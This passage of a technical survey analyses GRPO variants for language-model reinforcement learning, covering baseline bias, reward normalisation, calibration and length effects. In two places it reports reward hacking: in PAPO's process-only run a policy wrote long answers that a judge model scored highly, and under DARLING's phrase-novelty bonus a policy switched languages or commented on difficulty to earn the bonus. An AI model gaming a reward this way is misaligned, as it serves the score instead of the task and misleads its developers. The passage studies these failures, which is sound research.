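| DEPO | 39.4 | 530 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 905 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3 | 530 |

DEPO achieved most of DAPO's gain with almost no extra computation. The last row doesn't show how much the filter contributes, because Zhao and colleagues list no result for DAPO without a filter. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DEPO beat GRPO by 0.3 points on the dataset they used for the smaller model, and by 0.8 and 1.5 points on two others with more prompts that were too easy or too hard.

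Unlike dynamic sampling, this filter changes what the policy trains on. It excludes a prompt with a pass rate of 10 per cent, even though 57 per cent of that prompt's groups would be mixed. The predictor also receives no new results for excluded prompts, so a prompt wrongly rated as too hard stays excluded unless results from other prompts change its rating.

A third option is to sample larger groups for hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate the group size needed to bring GRPO's update within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group value. Their results roughly follow $1/\big(8\varepsilon p(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 10 per cent and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 28 answers and the exact calculation gives 36. Reaching this size matters only to a developer who wants the full extra weight that GRPO's division gives to hard prompts.

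Larger groups also recover less training signal than the table of uniform groups suggests. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, one group of 64 and eight groups of 8 both contain 3.2 correct answers on average. About five of the eight small groups are uniform, and nearly all of these contain only wrong answers. Even with an exact baseline, each of those wrong answers would have had an advantage of only −0.05.

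### The claim that group advantages are biased

Uniform groups also give rise to the claim in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) that GRPO and its variants underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones. The paper bases this claim on a comparison of the group-relative advantage, $\hat A_i = r_i - \bar r$, with the advantage under an exact baseline, $A_i = r_i - p$.

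Their theorem applies only to mixed groups, those with at least one correct and one wrong answer. The mean reward over all groups is $p$. All-correct groups contribute $p^G$ to this mean and all-wrong groups contribute nothing, so the mean reward in mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\bar r \mid \text{mixed}\big) = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

The expected mean reward of a mixed group is above $p$ when $p$ is below one half, below $p$ when $p$ is above one half, and equal to $p$ when $p$ is exactly one half. The expected error $\hat A_i - A_i$ in mixed groups is $p$ minus this expected mean, so it is negative for hard prompts and positive for easy ones.

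For $G = 8$ and $p = 0.1$, the formula gives an average baseline of $0.1/0.5695 \approx 0.176$ in mixed groups, instead of 0.1. A mixed group of 8 has a mean of at least 0.125, so at this pass rate the baseline is too high in every mixed group. The error shrinks quickly as groups get larger, and with 16 answers the average baseline is 0.123.

The theorem is correct, but a policy also samples uniform groups, and these have an error in the opposite direction. In an all-wrong group, the baseline is 0 instead of 0.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that the expected error is zero without the condition. They restrict the analysis to mixed groups because only these produce an update, but leaving out the zeros changes the average. For $G = 8$ and $p = 0.1$:

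| Answer | Exact advantage | Average advantage in mixed groups | Chance that its group is mixed | Average advantage in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.9 | +0.788 | nearly 100% | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | 52% | −0.088 |

Wrong answers in mixed groups receive too large a penalty, but the 48 per cent of wrong answers that are in uniform groups receive none. Over all groups, the average advantages of right and wrong answers are both seven-eighths of their exact values, because subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. The expected update therefore has the same direction as the pass-rate gradient but is 12.5 per cent shorter.

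### Why replacing uniform groups keeps the direction

Dynamic sampling removes the zeros, so it might seem to bring the bias back. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm replaces the discarded groups. Let $g(x)$ be the expected update for prompt $x$ over all groups and $u(x)$ its probability of a uniform group. Since uniform groups contribute nothing, the expected update from a mixed group is $g(x)/(1-u(x))$. Dynamic sampling keeps a group for prompt $x$ with probability $1-u(x)$. The average update per kept group is therefore

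$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\Big((1-u(x))\,\dfrac{g(x)}{1-u(x)}\Big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\big(1-u(x)\big)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, g(x)}{1-\bar u},$$

where $\bar u$ is the share of uniform groups across the dataset. Hard prompts contribute more per kept group, but the algorithm keeps their groups less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. The whole expected update is multiplied by one constant, which is 1.8 if 44 per cent of groups are uniform.

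Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 50 per cent and half have 10 per cent. With groups of 8, the easier prompts supply 64 per cent of the mixed groups and the harder ones 36 per cent. Keeping only the mixed groups multiplies the average update per group by 1.01 for the easier prompts and 1.76 for the harder ones. Multiplying each share by its factor gives 0.64 for both, so the balance between the two kinds of prompt is unchanged.

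The same calculation holds when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as DAPO does. Dynamic sampling therefore doesn't change GRPO's objective, at least for the first update on fresh samples. The improvement from 42 to 50 probably comes from steadier updates, each based on more generated answers, rather than from correcting a bias.

The cancellation requires fresh prompts drawn at random. If the algorithm instead resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, it keeps hard prompts as often as any others, and nothing offsets their larger updates. With groups of 8, this resampling multiplies the expected update by 3.0 on a prompt with a pass rate of 5 per cent, compared with 1.01 at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO seems to work this way. It improved the hardest prompts faster than GRPO did, but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

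### HA-DW

Yang and colleagues propose to correct the bias with History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). The algorithm keeps a running average $C$ of the policy's accuracy over past batches, which adapts faster when accuracy is changing. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi_i = \lambda_{\text{scale}}\, e^{D_i\,|\bar r - C|}.$$

$D_i$ is $+1$ for correct answers and $-1$ for wrong ones when the group's mean reward is below $C$, and the signs are reversed when the mean is above $C$. For example, if one of eight answers is correct, $C = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{scale}} = 1$, the correct answer's GRPO advantage rises from +2.65 to +3.85, and each wrong answer's advantage moves closer to zero, from −0.38 to −0.26.

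Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, another variant of GRPO, and trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 problems from MATH. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 2.9 points on five mathematics tests and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two programming tests. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain on a set of 500 MATH problems came from the hardest levels, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

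These results suggest that the reweighting is useful, but they don't show that a bias was holding GRPO back. If bias were the problem, larger groups should help in the same way. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, going from 8 to 16 answers removes 70 per cent of the error in the baseline. Yet with Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised GRPO's average on the mathematics tests only from 46.5 to 47.0, while HA-DW reached 48.7 with 8 answers. HA-DW also kept most of its gain, averaging 47.8 to 48.1, when Yang and colleagues replaced the running average $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

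Their direct check of the bias is inconclusive. From each of two datasets, they took 50 prompts that the policy had solved in exactly one of eight attempts, and sampled 128 new answers to each prompt. For 24 prompts from MATH and 15 from the other dataset, fewer than one in eight of the new answers were correct, so the baseline had been too high, as the theorem would suggest. For the other 26 and 35 prompts, it had been accurate or too low.

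A more likely explanation is that HA-DW changes how much each prompt counts. The multiplier depends only on an answer's reward, the number of correct answers in its group and a value fixed by earlier batches. Davis and Recht's result therefore applies, and the average update on a prompt remains a multiple of its pass-rate gradient. For very large groups without division by the standard deviation, and with $\lambda_{\text{scale}} = 1$, the multiple for a prompt with $p < C$ is

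$$(1-p)\,e^{C-p} + p\,e^{-(C-p)}.$$

With $C = 0.5$, this multiple is 1.41 at a pass rate of 10 per cent and 1 at 50 per cent. The corresponding formula for easy prompts also gives 1.41 at 90 per cent, although Yang and colleagues intended HA-DW to reduce the influence of easy prompts. As the policy improves and $C$ rises to 0.8, the multiples become 1.86 at 10 per cent and 1.09 at 90 per cent, so HA-DW increasingly favours hard prompts. Separating this effect from the removal of a bias would require comparing HA-DW with a method that gives each prompt the same weight as HA-DW does, but doesn't alter the balance between correct and wrong answers.

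## Normalising graded, noisy and combined rewards

Rewards for helpfulness, safety and honesty are seldom 0 or 1. A reward model returns a decimal number, an AI judge may grade answers on a scale, and developers often add several scores together. Dividing by the group's standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts if rewards are pass-or-fail, but if they are graded or combined, it can also magnify errors in the scores, teach the policy to prefer a worse answer, or let a minor reward override the main one.

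### Scores that differ by 0.01

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it discards the scale of the differences between scores. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 2.30, 2.31, 2.31 and 2.30. The standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO turns the scores into advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. Scores of 1, 3, 3 and 1 would produce the same advantages. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.25 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.01, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 2.

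In a group of two, normalisation keeps only the order of the rewards. Each reward lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap between them.

This does most harm when small gaps are mostly error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward of answer $i$ as its true quality $f_i$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$:

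$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad s^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2.$$

Suppose the rewards for two prompts contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true quality of the answers to the first prompt has a standard deviation of 1. The answers to the second are all equally good, so their rewards differ only because of noise. If the algorithm only subtracts each group's mean, the second prompt contributes 0.25 per cent of the total squared advantage. If it also divides by each group's standard deviation, the second prompt contributes half.

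Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a matching bound on the gradient. They treat the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as known exactly and show that the expected squared error of GRPO's gradient on that prompt is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2 .$$

Without the division, the formula does not contain $\operatorname{Var}(r)$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the minimum error grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. This growth is limited because $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ includes the noise and cannot fall below $\tau^2$. In the example, the factor $\tau^2/\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is about 0.0025 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, a 400-fold difference.

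The division multiplies a prompt's signal and noise by the same number, so that prompt's own gradient stays as reliable as before, but an unreliable gradient gets as much influence on the batch as a reliable one. Wang and colleagues also bound the ratio of signal to noise by $\sqrt{G\operatorname{Var}(r)}/\tau$. This bound is loose because it equals $\sqrt{G}$ even when the rewards are pure noise and the signal is zero. Their proof still works with $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ in place of $\operatorname{Var}(r)$, which gives a tighter bound. If the standard deviation of true quality is a tenth of the noise's, the signal from 8 answers is at most 28 per cent of the noise.

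Their remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance and drop those with the least. With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but lowered it from 70.9 to 67.9 per cent on FrozenLake, a navigation task. Reward variance can also reflect luck rather than real differences. When the researchers trained with PPO and made movement in FrozenLake more random, filtering helped at up to 50 per cent randomness but not at 80 per cent.

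Simply dropping the division did not help these agents. Without filtering, Dr. GRPO reached 23.2 per cent on FrozenLake, against GRPO's 70.9, and the two were within a point on the other three tasks. FrozenLake's reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and only 2 per cent of moves were random in the standard version, so the division had little noise to magnify. Training also included a bonus for varied output, which does not shrink when the advantages do. Without the division, the reward may have been too weak relative to the bonus.

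### Removing the division with a learned reward model

Li and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with 8 answers per prompt and rewards from a reward model. In two further versions, they multiplied the reward by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group, either in its four-word phrases or in its meaning. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and to the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in per cent.

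| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × new phrases | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division improved five of the six results. The AlpacaEval results are the more consistent evidence, because all three versions gained and the Arena-Hard figures have error margins of roughly 3 to 4 points. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with error-free rewards of 0 and 1.

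The noise argument predicts this pattern, but the experiment did not vary the noise. Removing the division also gives more weight to prompts whose scores are widely spread, which could help even if the reward model made no errors. A cleaner test would be to add known amounts of noise to the same rewards and check whether dividing does more harm as the noise increases.

### Overconfidence about chance events

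A reward can also be noisy because the answer has to predict a random outcome. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so a prediction $\hat p$ earns $\log \hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability $p$.

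GRPO nevertheless rewards exaggeration. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.8 | Advantage of 0.8, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.8, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.22 | +0.07 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −1.20 | −1.61 | −0.20 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.64 | −0.014 | +0.4 |

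The 0.8 prediction scores slightly better than the other if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. Subtracting the mean preserves this difference, and the average update moves away from 0.8. GRPO gives the small gain and the large loss equal weight, so the more frequent outcome determines the direction of the average update. The higher of any two predictions has an average advantage of $2p-1$, or +0.4 here, so GRPO also favours 0.9 over 0.8 and 0.99 over 0.9.

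For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average advantage of a prediction as

$$p\,\frac{\log \hat p-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities if it doesn't. When the predictions lie above one half, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward.

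The consequence is easiest to see when the predictions lie close together, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$. The average advantages then simplify to

$$\text{with division: } (2p-1)\,\frac{\hat p-m}{d}, \qquad \text{without: } \frac{(p-m)(\hat p-m)}{m(1-m)}.$$

Without the division, the pressure stops once the mean prediction $m$ reaches the true probability $p$. With it, the pressure depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half, and it continues until the predictions reach an extreme. This happens because every answer in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the divisor changes with the outcome and alters the balance between wins and losses. A single divisor for the whole batch should largely avoid this, although Bereket and Leskovec did not test one.

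Their first experiment used a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. The 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with a randomly drawn true probability. After GRPO training, the model predicted 0.01 for every category with a true probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a measured trait of human cells. The data came from laboratory experiments, and the test genes were absent from training.

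| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Accuracy, the share of predictions on the right side of one half, was almost the same for all methods, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Clipping and reused samples did not cause the problem, because the synthetic results hardly changed when the researchers made ten clipped updates per batch instead of one.

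A different scoring rule is unlikely to help. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between prediction and outcome. In a group of two, the bias is identical for any rule that favours higher predictions when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't, because GRPO keeps only the order of the two rewards.

### Adding rewards before or after normalising

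Developers who want an answer to be correct, safe and well formatted often add the separate rewards and let GRPO normalise the sum. A reward with a wide spread then dominates one with a narrow spread, regardless of which matters more. Normalising the sum can also hide how much better one answer is than another. In a group of two, an answer that beats the other on both correctness and style gets an advantage of +1, the same as an answer that wins on style alone.

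GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. MO-GRPO, another variant for several objectives, also scales each reward by its own spread. The table compares normalising before adding with adding before normalising for a group of two answers, with each answer's correctness and style scores in brackets.

| First answer | Second answer | First answer's advantage, sum normalised | First answer's advantage, each reward normalised |
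|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | +1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 0.70) | (0, 0.71) | +1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, separate normalisation distinguishes a win on two rewards from a win on one. In the last row, the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, but a style difference of 0.01 cancels the entire advantage. Normalising each reward separately therefore suits rewards with a few distinct levels, such as whether an answer passed a test or used the required format. With noisy graded rewards, it magnifies the noise in each one. Developers can reduce a reward's weight after normalising it, but this doesn't restore the difference between a large gap and a small one.

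### Side rewards in uniform groups

Normalising the sum can magnify a small reward when all answers are equally correct. Suppose eight answers are correct, and a format reward adds 0.01 to seven of them. The rewards are 1.01 seven times and 1.00 once, so GRPO gives the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the eighth answer were wrong and the other seven were correct. In a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers, the same format reward changes an answer's advantage by only about 0.02.

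A small coefficient therefore limits a side reward only when correctness varies within the group. As training succeeds and more groups become uniformly correct, format or length determines a growing share of the updates. The same happens on prompts the policy never solves, where it learns to produce well-formatted wrong answers. Without the division, the eighth answer's advantage would be −0.009, and the side reward's effect would stay proportional to its coefficient.

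*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a second reward in uniform groups. A language model judges the reasoning against a reference solution and gives 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for fully correct reasoning. PAPO normalises correctness over the whole group and this process score only among the correct answers, then adds the two advantages. The table shows a group of four. Its last column shows a simpler alternative, in which GRPO normalises the product of correctness and process score.

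| Answer | Process score | Correctness advantage | Process advantage | PAPO total | GRPO on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 | +0.90 |
| Correct, sound | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 | +0.90 |
| Correct, minor flaw | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

A wrong answer gains nothing from a high process score, but a correct answer with a minor flaw can get a negative advantage, in which case the update makes that answer less likely.

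Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with groups of 8 answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GRPO with only a correctness reward peaked at 46.3 per cent and later fell to 43.0, while PAPO reached 51.3. By the end of training, 69 per cent of answers had an advantage of zero under GRPO, against about 44 per cent under PAPO. PAPO also improved average accuracy in all five model configurations they tested.

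The product scored 46.7, barely better than correctness alone. Tan and colleagues partly blame groups in which every answer is correct, but in such a group the product equals the process score, so GRPO and PAPO compute identical advantages. PAPO's lead must therefore come from mixed groups, where it separates sound from flawed correct answers more strongly, by 2.1 instead of 1.2 in the example. Restricting the process score to correct answers mattered less, since normalising it over the whole group scored 49.6.

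Training with the process score as the only reward failed. Accuracy rose to 44.0 per cent in the first 300 steps, but then the answers grew longer without improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps, while the process score climbed to its maximum. The policy had hacked the reward by learning to write long answers that the judge scored highly.

Tan and colleagues tested whether any signal in uniform groups would help by replacing the process score with other quantities. Random scores did worse than GRPO. When longer correct answers received higher scores, accuracy on OlympiadBench briefly reached 47.0 per cent and then fell to 40.5. When the length score also applied to wrong answers, accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent. The side reward therefore has to measure something worth learning, because it is the policy's only learning signal in uniform groups.

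The judge also has to be accurate. Its score matched the majority of three human annotators on 94.6 per cent of correct answers. If its errors are independent, 36 per cent of all-correct groups of 8 contain at least one score that differs from the human majority. When one answer in such a group is wrongly graded lower and the other seven share the same grade, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A stronger judge with five grades instead of three raised PAPO's score to 54.7 per cent.

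### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Some rewards depend on how an answer compares with the rest of its group. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike, and Li and colleagues' main method, DARLING, tries to prevent this. It uses a classifier to decide which answers to a prompt mean the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug", each of those two keeps two-thirds of its quality reward, and the other two jokes keep all of theirs.

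DARLING worked well with groups of 8 and no division by the standard deviation. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. The version that rewarded new four-word phrases was easier to exploit. On mathematics problems, the policy often earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its average accuracy was 22.5 per cent, slightly below GRPO's 23.4 per cent.

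Such rewards invalidate the proof that the baseline itself is neutral. RLOO's baseline is neutral only if answer $i$ doesn't affect the other answers' rewards. With a diversity bonus, an unusual answer also makes every other answer in the group more distinctive, which raises their rewards and therefore the unusual answer's own baseline.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the policy then learns. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that answer $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ answers can expect when $y$ is in their group. Apart from a constant factor, the expected update is

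$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big(\big(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big).$$

Maximising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = 1$, so that an answer gets full credit for its effect on the others. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives $\alpha = 0$. RLOO, and GRPO without the division, both give $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$ because they subtract the other answers' mean reward, so they penalise an answer for raising the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, in which an answer gains only by beating the others.

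For a bonus based on the distance between pairs of answers, the loss is easy to calculate. Each unit of bonus that an answer earns for itself also adds one unit in total to the others. The correct weight is therefore 2, while GRPO's is $1-1/(G-1)$. The share that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

which is 0 for a group of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It never reaches one half, the share that a baseline from outside the group would preserve. In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus, which cancels when the algorithm compares them. Two different good answers and two copies of one good answer all get an advantage of zero. DARLING's product doesn't solve this, since in a group of two the difference between the answers only magnifies the gap in quality. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, even that effect disappears.

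Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which sets $\alpha$ to 1. For groups of three or more, an answer's advantage is $G$ times the change in the group's mean reward from adding that answer. For groups of two, the algorithm compares the pair's total reward with an estimate of the average total given the other answer. Bonuses based on pairs need no further calls to a reward model.

They tested the theory with Qwen3.5-9B. In a task with four possible answers and a diversity bonus, they predicted the final answer probabilities for 12 training runs, and all 12 ended close to the predictions. A second task used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, and rewarded the model for reproducing the spread of human opinion. With two answers per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

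A larger coefficient on the bonus can repair GRPO in some cases. If the bonus depends only on the distance between two answers, multiplying the coefficient by 3 in groups of 4, or by 7/3 in groups of 8, restores the correct average update. No coefficient does this exactly if the bonus also depends on quality, as in DARLING. In a test with graded quality and distances between answers, the best coefficient still recovered on average 89 per cent of the best attainable objective in groups of 4 and 96 per cent in groups of 8, but only 11 per cent in groups of 2.

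## Sharing one reward over the tokens of an answer

Centring and scaling produce one advantage per answer, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. GRPO gives every token the advantage of its whole answer and then averages over the tokens. The averaging rule determines how much a token in a long answer counts relative to one in a short answer, and GRPO's rule can make wrong answers longer. Several newer methods vary the advantage within an answer without training a critic.

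### Three averaging rules

Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ its advantage and $g_{i,t}$ the gradient of the log-probability of its token $t$. On fresh samples, the update for one prompt is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean per answer (GRPO):}\quad & \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} A_i\, g_{i,t} \\
\text{mean over all tokens (DAPO):}\quad & \frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} A_i\, g_{i,t} \\
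\text{division by a constant (Dr. GRPO):}\quad & \frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} A_i\, g_{i,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The constant $C$ can be the maximum number of tokens allowed in an answer. The policy gradient is a sum over all tokens, so dividing it by a constant keeps its direction and only changes the effective learning rate.

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, and two correct answers of 450 tokens each. The average length is 500 tokens. The table uses $C = 2{,}000$ and leaves out the factor $1/G$, which all three rules share.

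| Rule | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per answer | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over all tokens | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Division by a constant | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

GRPO's rule gives each token in the long wrong answer a tenth of the penalty it gives each token in the short one. The other two rules weight all tokens in the group equally.

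DAPO's rule still differs from division by a constant because its divisor changes from group to group. If answers average 500 tokens on one prompt and 5,000 on another, each token on the first prompt counts ten times as much. A long answer also increases its own group's divisor, so a weaker form of GRPO's length bias remains when groups are small.

### Why the baseline matters for length

The effect of GRPO's rule is easiest to see as a change in the reward. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update for a prompt with pass rate $p$ is proportional to

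$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left(\frac{r(y)-p}{L(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right).$$

This is the policy gradient for a reward of $(r-p)/L$, with $p$ held fixed. At a pass rate of 20 per cent, a correct answer receives +0.008 if it has 100 tokens and +0.0008 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer receives −0.002 at 100 tokens and −0.0002 at 1,000. The policy can therefore increase this reward by making correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

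After division by length, subtracting the baseline changes the expected gradient, because $p/L$ depends on the length of the sampled answer. Without a baseline, a wrong answer would score zero at any length, so the pressure to lengthen wrong answers comes from combining a baseline with division by length.

The rule doesn't necessarily make all answers longer. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pressure to shorten correct answers has the same total weight as the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. If length were unrelated to correctness, the two pressures would cancel for any habit that affects both correct and wrong answers, such as general wordiness. The rule mainly encourages length when the policy is likely to fail, for example when it is stuck and keeps trying new approaches.

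### Evidence that wrong answers lengthen

Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, while accuracy was similar. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

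Liu and colleagues also found the flaw in code for PPO. PPO's formula adds up the token terms, but five open-source implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided the sum by the length of the answer. They suspect that developers kept this habit from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of fixed length and the divisor is therefore constant. GRPO averages in the same way, so the fact that answers also grew in earlier experiments with this PPO code doesn't rule out the averaging as the cause.

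*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. A simpler method that gave correct and wrong answers equal weight showed the same pattern. Training only on correct answers kept lengths roughly constant, but the model solved 54 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 71 per cent under GRPO.

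These results suggest that wrong answers cause the growth, but not necessarily through the division by length. As the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may lead to longer attempts under any averaging rule. This selection would be weaker in the run that used only correct answers, because that model solved fewer puzzles. Samineni and colleagues also did not run GRPO without the division. They partly blame giving all tokens the same advantage, but this alone cannot be the cause, because the exact policy gradient does it too.

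An experiment by Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, offers indirect support. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using only the wrong answers in one run and only the correct ones in another. Reducing the maximum answer length in tests from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens lowered the 2024 AIME score by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong answers and by 3.8 for the one trained on correct answers. The first model apparently relied more on long outputs.

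Neither Liu and colleagues nor Samineni and colleagues report how much of the growth in answer length the averaging rule explains. The rule cannot explain all of it, because answers also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Some of that growth may be useful reasoning, but length alone is poor evidence of this. Liu and colleagues found more self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning, than in its base model, but answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. A cleaner test of the averaging rule would change only the divisor and compare the lengths of wrong answers to the same problems throughout training.

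### The process reward already in GRPO

None of the three rules distinguishes a good step from a bad one within a single answer, but GRPO does this to some extent across a group of answers. When several answers begin with the same text, the shared tokens receive the advantages of all these answers, and the average works like a process reward, a score for an intermediate step.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Four answers share opening X, and three of them are correct. The other four share opening Y, and one is correct. With equal lengths, the average advantage is +0.5 for the tokens of X and −0.5 for those of Y. In general, the average for an opening $h$ is

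$$\frac{\hat p_h-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\hat p_h$ is the share of correct answers among those that begin with $h$. GRPO thus compares the measured pass rate after a step with that of the whole group, although nobody has scored the step.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Save the Good Prefix* that it is a problem when correct and wrong answers share their first steps, because some updates then make those steps more likely and others make them less likely. But some cancellation is appropriate, because if an opening leads to success exactly as often as the group average, the group provides no reason to change its probability.

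Dividing each answer's advantage by its length can distort this implicit reward. Suppose a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 100 share an opening and have advantages of 1 and -1. Each shared token then receives a total of $0.001 - 0.01 = -0.009$, although one of the two answers was correct. The implicit reward also depends on answers sharing identical text, which long answers do only at the beginning. After two answers diverge, all remaining tokens of each answer receive the same advantage.

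### Comparing actions in the same situation

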